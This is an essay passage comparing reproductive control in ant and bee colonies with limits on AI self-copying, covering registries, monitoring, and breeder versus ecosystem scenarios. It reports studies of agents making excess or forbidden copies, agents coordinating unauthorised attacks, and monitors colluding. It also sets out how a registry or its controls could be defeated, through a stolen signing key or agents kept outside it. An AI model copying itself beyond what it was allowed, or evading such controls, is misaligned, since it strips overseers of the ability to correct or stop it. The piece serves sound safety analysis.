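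These numbers are only tentative evidence that even complete sterility is reversible, because they are reconstructed from living species, and the relationships between species within a genus are largely unknown. If a genus contains both sterile and fertile species, placing them wrongly on the family tree can create apparent changes that never happened. The case would be stronger if a species whose workers have working ovaries were firmly placed deep within a group whose workers have none, and if there were evidence of how its workers regained them.

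Workers have regained at least one other lost trait. Ant queens and males have three simple eyes on top of the head, which workers of many species lack. *Latent gene network expression underlies partial re-evolution of a polyphenic trait* reports that workers of two species, *Camponotus gibbinotus* and *Polyrhachis bihamata*, independently regained one of the three. In related species whose adult workers have none, some of the genes for making these eyes are still active in worker larvae. The genes for ovaries also persist because queens need them, but workers might regain ovaries less easily if their embryos have no germ cells.

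### Did policing make ovaries useless?

If workers had already stopped laying because policing left them too little to gain from it (acquiescence), selection could then have eliminated their ovaries, saving the resources needed to grow them. Wenseleers and colleagues describe permanent sterility as the endpoint of this process, but they could not test the idea because they did not know whether the ancestors of ants and bees without worker ovaries had policing. Policing can't be observed among living workers without ovaries, since they lay no eggs for their nestmates to destroy. Close relatives whose workers still have ovaries would provide better evidence.

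Relatedness gives this explanation little support. Most stingless bee queens mate once, so relatedness alone would not favour policing by workers. Policing could still have evolved in the ancestors of *Frieseomelitta* if it made colonies more efficient or if the queen did it herself. Turner and colleagues found no correlation across 60 ant species between a queen's number of mates and her workers' capacity to breed, which counts against relatedness as the main cause but not against other reasons for policing.

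Ant workers seem to have refrained from reproducing before they lost the ability to do so. In the reconstruction by Turner and colleagues, workers of the earliest ants most likely had no offspring while their queen was present (probability 0.78). They could probably mate and produce both sexes, but this is much less certain (0.59, with an interval from under 0.01 to 0.97). Workers then usually lost their abilities in steps. Their capacity for sexual reproduction declined first, then they could produce only males, and finally they became sterile. Some lineages appear to have gone directly from full capacity to sterility, although the intermediate steps may have been too brief to detect. A gradual loss fits Bourke's account better than Boomsma's, but the estimates for the first ants are too uncertain to decide between them.

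Large colonies probably contributed to workers' loss of mating. Turner and colleagues tested 124 species and found that workers lost sexual reproduction more often in large colonies than in small ones, although the evidence was positive but not strong on the scale they used. A separate analysis of 44 species suggested that losing sexual reproduction also favoured larger colonies. Turner and colleagues describe their conclusions as robust to three methods, but the third, a reconstruction of ancestral colony sizes, showed only a non-significant trend.

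Colony size did not predict complete sterility. This makes sense if large colonies mainly reduce a worker's chance of replacing the queen, because a worker can have sons without replacing her. *Cardiocondyla obscurior* workers have no ovaries even though their colonies contain only a few dozen workers, while honeybee workers still have them in colonies of tens of thousands.

Caste specialisation is another possible cause. Matte and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Innovation in ant larval feeding*, conclude that large differences between queens and workers evolved together with social complexity as adults gained control over larval development. A worker specialised for other tasks might have little use for ovaries. But Turner and colleagues found no correlation between workers' reproductive capacity and the difference in head size between queens and workers. They had both measurements for only 32 species,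 so they could easily have missed a correlation.

### The cost of losing a queen

If an orphaned honeybee colony cannot rear a new queen, its workers can still lay eggs that produce a last batch of males. But a colony whose workers have no ovaries depends entirely on the brood its queen left behind. In *Convergent eusocial evolution is based on a shared reproductive groundplan*, researchers removed the queens from 27 pharaoh ant colonies, each with about 400 workers and 400 larvae. The workers laid no eggs, so the remaining brood aged with no new brood to replace it.

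Pharaoh ant colonies that lose their queens can rear new queens and males from existing eggs and very young larvae. While queens are present, colony members kill many of the young larvae that would become queens or males, but they stop when the queens disappear, according to *Transcriptomic basis and evolution of the ant nurse-larval social interactome*. Caste becomes fixed by the end of the first larval stage and probably in the egg, so workers cannot turn an older worker larva into a queen. If no suitable eggs or young larvae remain, the colony cannot replace its queens or produce more males.

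Suppose that one colony in ten reaches this state and that workers with ovaries could then have reared 100 males. The other nine colonies would each have to produce about 11 extra males to make up for the loss. They might manage this if workers without ovaries needed less food or spent less time competing, but there are no good measurements of these savings.

Having several queens reduces a colony's risk of being left without an egg-layer. If each queen independently has a 10% chance of dying before the colony can replace her, that risk is 10% with one queen and 0.1% with three. Turner and colleagues found that workers had less capacity to breed in species with more queens, but their tests of whether one caused the other gave conflicting results.

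## What do insect colonies suggest about limiting the copying of AI systems?

Fire ant workers cannot reproduce because they have no ovaries, but AI systems have no such built-in limit. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run another copy. Some evolutionary biologists want humans to keep strict control over this copying, because they think AI systems that reproduced on their own would evolve in dangerous ways.

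The AI researchers argue mainly from animal breeding, antibiotic resistance and computer simulations of evolution. Social insects offer another kind of evidence, since a honeybee colony contains thousands of workers that could reproduce but rarely do. The comparisons below between insects and controls on AI are inferences, not the researchers' findings.

### What could replicate, and who decides?

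A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights. An agent is a system that uses one or more instances, along with tools, to carry out a task. Some agents can launch other agents or change the instructions, memory and code that their successors use.

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer decide who copies them. Agents also launch many instances on a person's behalf. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) report in *Ecology of AI Agents* that developers train some recent models to delegate work to further agents, and that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. In such cases somebody approves the overall task, but probably not each agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations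 now contain AI agents they never approved.

Evolution requires both copying and inherited differences that affect how many copies each variant leaves. Exact copies of a weight file have no such differences, so they can spread but not evolve, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Agents that alter what their successors inherit could evolve. In Hintze's experiments, very small language models that reproduced with errors improved under selection, but it is still impractical for a large model to train its own successor.

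Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask whether a system can create instances, whether successors inherit changes, what produces variation, what makes some variants more successful than others, and what outside resources the system can reach.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, made the case for controlling AI reproduction in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). In their breeder scenario, humans decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with livestock. In their ecosystem scenario, variants compete without human direction, and those that spread best become most common. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology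 into a new phase of evolution*, parasitic programs evolved to exploit their neighbours, which then evolved resistance.

Müller and colleagues consider breeding AI systems safer than letting them evolve in an ecosystem, but still risky. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape, unlike the milk production that farmers select for in cows. They therefore want humans to approve any deployment an agent attempts and to keep records of where modified versions come from.

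*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, calls above all for complete central human control over AI reproduction. It argues that imperfect control would favour systems that could escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

In a July 2026 essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that current AI is domesticated. He treats control over reproduction as the difference between domesticated and feral animals, and by that standard he considers house cats only partly domesticated. An AI agent that launches other agents without approval might be in a similar position.

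In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that developers, customers and regulators all favour obedient systems, so selection currently works against selfishness. Even the self-improving coding agents that worry Müller and colleagues reproduce according to their scores on tests that humans chose. Boudry adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The chess example is weak because a chess program cannot do anything outside the game.

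Müller and colleagues object that many people can copy and modify published weights, and that some will select for harmful traits. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even with many breeders. He may be right about evolution, but this does not show that anyone controls the copying, since none of a thousand independent breeders can enforce a limit on the others.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years. But a hidden fault in a model's weights is immediately present in every copy, whereas one in a dog may affect only that dog and its descendants.

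Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how soon such agents could appear and how much damage they would do. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, partly because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The parasitic Cape bees fit this pattern, but they still destroy thousands of colonies a year.

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a different outcome in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They argue that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. Humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). This would be more like the partnership of unrelated microbes that produced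 complex cells than like an insect colony, which is a family.

A limit on copying would not necessarily prevent human dependence on AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes one route in which AI systems influence human evolution without reproducing, and thinks current language models broadly fit that description. This route would not by itself create a new evolutionary individual, because humans and AI would not reproduce as a unit. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) also cautions that AI's growing complexity is not yet evidence of a major evolutionary transition.

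### Three kinds of limit

A limit on copying could rest on incapacity, deterrence or self-restraint. These correspond roughly to three arguments in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that it could not cause one given the safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument holds that it would not cause one even though it could.

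| Limit | AI system | Insect comparison | Closest safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The agent lacks the skill, access or resources to copy itself | Fire ant workers have no ovaries | Inability if it lacks skill, control if safeguards deny it access |
| Deterrence | Enforcers remove unauthorised copies so reliably that making them achieves nothing | Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs | Control |
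| Self-restraint | The agent could copy itself but does not | Workers with working ovaries do not lay | Trustworthiness |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and later on trustworthiness as AI becomes more powerful. Ants seem to have evolved in roughly the opposite order, since their workers probably stopped breeding in the queen's presence before they lost the ability to breed. An AI system's ability to copy itself is unlikely to disappear in the same way, because it depends on general skills that developers want to improve.

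### Incapacity

Until recently, AI systems' lack of skill was a plausible reason to be confident that they would not copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the separate skills that self-replication requires. Seven leading models could not yet perform all of them.

By October 2026, Zhou and Freeman had reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that some models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. They estimated that small models might be only months from being able to replicate on ordinary consumer devices. Such a system might spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but it could not be shut off from any central point. Hintze thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs. The two assessments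 are compatible because they concern models of very different sizes.

Restricting access to weights and computing power can stop an AI agent from copying itself even when it has the skill to do so. Honeybee workers keep nearly all female larvae from becoming queens by rationing their food, whereas *Melipona* larvae, sealed in with enough food for either caste, become queens far more often. Restrictions on AI agents should likewise work best when someone controls every source an agent could use, which is much harder once weights are published.

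Being completely unable to reproduce also has drawbacks. Workers without ovaries cannot produce a last batch of males when their queen dies. Similarly, agents that cannot launch other agents cannot divide up a large task or replace an instance that fails. Developers may therefore prefer to let agents make copies with permission, which leaves the ability in place.

### Deterrence

Enforcement can remove unauthorised copies, and it can also discourage agents from making them. Removal can work without discouraging anyone. Crawley and Tanaka model a population of AI agents in which each agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q and adds an average of κ agents. In the same interval, a fraction μ of the existing agents disappear. The population grows when:

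κq > μ

If κ is 2 and q is 5%, each agent adds an average of 0.1 new agents per interval, so the population shrinks if more than 10% of agents disappear in that time.

The result changes when agents cooperate, because a larger group may be more likely to succeed. With κ still at 2 and 30% of the agents disappearing in each interval, the population grows only if the chance of success exceeds 15%. If ten agents have a 10% chance and 100 have a 25% chance, the smaller group shrinks by an average of 10% per interval while the larger one grows by 20%. Tests on a few agents could therefore miss a danger that appears only in large populations. However, larger groups might also be easier to detect, and Crawley and Tanaka present this as a simple model, not a forecast.

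Removing copies faster than they multiply may still not be enough. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that unauthorised lineages can accumulate if new ones keep arising, even when each lineage is shrinking.

Enforcement must be stricter to deter attempts when an agent loses little by trying. This is why the policing threshold in the honeybee model is so high, about 99.8%. If an agent making an unauthorised copy loses 1% of what a surviving copy would be worth to it, enforcement must remove more than 99% of copies to make the attempt a losing one on average. This calculation applies only to agents that weigh gains and losses in this way, or to populations in which selection has the same effect.

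Insect colonies can also help us judge whether control over reproduction must be perfect. Some anarchic honeybee workers escape policing, but their sons still depend on a queen to reproduce, and anarchy remains rare. Parasitic Cape bees, whose daughters can invade other colonies, have spread much further.

The difference suggests that imperfect control is less dangerous when unauthorised copies depend on the system they exploit. A copy that can run only on its developer's servers stops when the developer turns them off, whereas one that can run elsewhere is more like a Cape bee. Rainey gives the similar example of transmissible cancers, which began as cells in one animal's body and now spread between animals as independent lineages.

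### Self-restraint

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would make copies without being told to. The researchers gave 21 models realistic tasks on a computer cluster, such as keeping an online service running as demand changed. Making some copies was a sensible response to that task, so they measured whether the agent made more than the task required. Across the study, over half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than needed.

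A model's ability to copy itself was a poor guide to whether it would limit its copying. Each model attempted the online service task ten times. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in every trial, but Qwen averaged 6.6 copies and always exceeded the required number, while Claude averaged two and never exceeded it. These results do not show that Qwen was trying to escape or preserve itself, because it may have misjudged the task.

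An agent could also limit its number of copies and still disobey instructions. When the researchers told agents not to use cluster resources, o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made none. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, although never more than the original task required. The instructions conflicted with the task, so it is hard to say which response the person giving them would have preferred.

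The evidence on unprompted copying is also open to interpretation. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as evidence that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting. Zhang and colleagues instead group that study with tests that measured ability through direct instructions or artificial tasks. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves, but it is clearer evidence of what models can do than of what agents do in normal use.

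Many more honeybee workers activate their ovaries after losing their queen, so anyone who observed only colonies with a queen would greatly underestimate how many workers can breed. An AI agent's restraint in a closely monitored test may be equally poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues identify the general problem, that conditions after deployment differ from those in testing, as a major difficulty for trustworthiness arguments.

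### Registering copies

Enforcers need a way to tell authorised copies from unauthorised ones. Rana and Singh propose that developers sign each version of an agent, keep records of its ancestry and be able to revoke its authorisation. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that links every agent, including copies made by other agents, to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. Organisations would admit only registered agents.

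A registration would have much the same purpose as the queen's chemical mark on an egg, which shows who laid it. A digital signature can show who approved a file, but an exact copy of the file carries the same signature. To limit the number of copies, a registry would therefore have to identify each running instance and check it against a record that the agent cannot alter.

Forgery could also do more damage with AI than in an insect colony. A worker whose eggs resemble the queen's gains a few sons, but someone who stole a registry's signing key could authorise any number of copies. Ants' complex egg marks suggest that a system is safer when a forger has to copy several features at once. An AI registry might get similar protection by requiring approval from several independent parties. Agents outside the registry would still be a problem, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside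 the framework among the limits of their proposal.

Even a reliable check can produce many false removals when unauthorised copies are rare. Suppose there are a million registered instances and 100 unregistered ones. A check that catches 99% of the unregistered instances and wrongly flags 0.1% of the registered ones would flag 99 unregistered instances and 1,000 registered ones, so about 91% of its removals would be mistakes.

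Honeybee colonies can tolerate workers removing the wrong eggs because eggs take few resources to produce and the queen soon replaces most of those removed. Shutting down an AI instance by mistake similarly does little harm if its owner can restart it without losing work, but it could be dangerous if the instance is running medical equipment. Automatic removal would make most sense for instances that are easy to restore, with temporary suspension and human review for the rest.

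### Agents that report other agents

Checking every copy may be too much work for people, so AI systems could help by reporting unregistered agents. Boudry expects that docile AI systems will have to hunt down feral ones. This would resemble worker policing, in which thousands of workers can inspect eggs that a single queen could not guard alone.

Whether an AI monitor reported other agents would depend on its training and instructions, because it lacks the evolved interest in kin and colony output that leads workers to police one another. It might also cooperate with the agents it was supposed to report. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident in which OpenAI agents used a message board to share discoveries and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

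Monitors built from different models might reduce this risk, since copies of one model may miss the same problems. The insect evidence is mixed on whether enforcers need to differ from those they police. Honeybee half-sisters police one another, but so do the genetically identical workers of *Platythyrea punctata*.

Enforcers can also attack the wrong target. *Dinoponera* workers often seized nestmates that had been marked with a breeder's secretion by researchers rather than by the breeder. An AI system that disabled any agent reported to it would be vulnerable to similar errors or abuse. A report should therefore trigger an independent check of the registry before anyone removes the agent.

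### Losing the central authority

A registry could fail because of a technical fault, a stolen key or the collapse of the organisation running it. When a honeybee colony loses its queen for good, many of its workers begin to breed. The reverse would be safer for AI, with permission to copy expiring unless the authority renews it.

Under that arrangement, however, a brief failure could prevent legitimate users from replacing agents they rely on. A registry with a designated successor and backup records would be more like a termite colony, which can often turn a helper into a breeder, than a honeybee colony, which has only days to start rearing a new queen. The succession rules would have to be clear in advance, because if several authorities each claimed the right to approve copies, the limit could be as weak as if there were no authority.

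### Where the comparison fails

Insect colonies do not provide a model for central human control of AI copying. A queen belongs to the colony and produces the offspring herself, and selection acts on her as well as on her workers. Humans who authorise AI copies would be outside the population they control, which makes them more like beekeepers than queens. Domestication is therefore probably the better biological comparison for the breeder scenario.

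Most enforcement in a colony happens without the queen's direction. Honeybee workers, for example, police one another, and the queen's pheromone may only signal that she is present. A colony can therefore concentrate reproduction in one individual while spreading enforcement across thousands. This gives some support to distributed monitoring of AI, but none to the idea that a single authority could monitor everything itself.

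Relatedness has no clear equivalent in AI. It matters in insects because of how selection has acted on their genes, and current AI models have no comparable history. The formula for voluntary restraint, (1 − r)/(1 + r), predicts that no workers should lay in a colony of perfect clones, where r is 1, but that prediction doesn't carry over to AI copies with the same weights. Two such copies can have opposing aims if one is negotiating for a buyer and the other for a seller.

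Acquiescence, which in honeybees probably evolved over many generations of policing, is equally hard to transfer to AI systems. Removing exact copies of a model cannot produce restraint in this way, because exact copies have no inherited differences for selection to act on. Restraint could appear much faster than in bees if developers trained a model not to copy itself, or if a model predicted that its copies would not survive. But it would then depend on how well the training carried over to new situations, or on whether the model continued to predict enforcement.

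Living insects are also a biased sample of attempts at control. Biologists can study the colonies and species whose conflicts stayed manageable, but many that failed have left no descendants. We therefore cannot use the success of honeybee policing to estimate how often a new system of enforcement would work.

Finally, a reproductive monopoly determines who breeds but doesn't limit how fast a population grows. A honeybee colony with a single breeder can still grow quickly and produce swarms. Similarly, if only one organisation could authorise AI copies, it could still approve more than anyone could safely monitor. Preventing that would also require a limit on the total number of copies.
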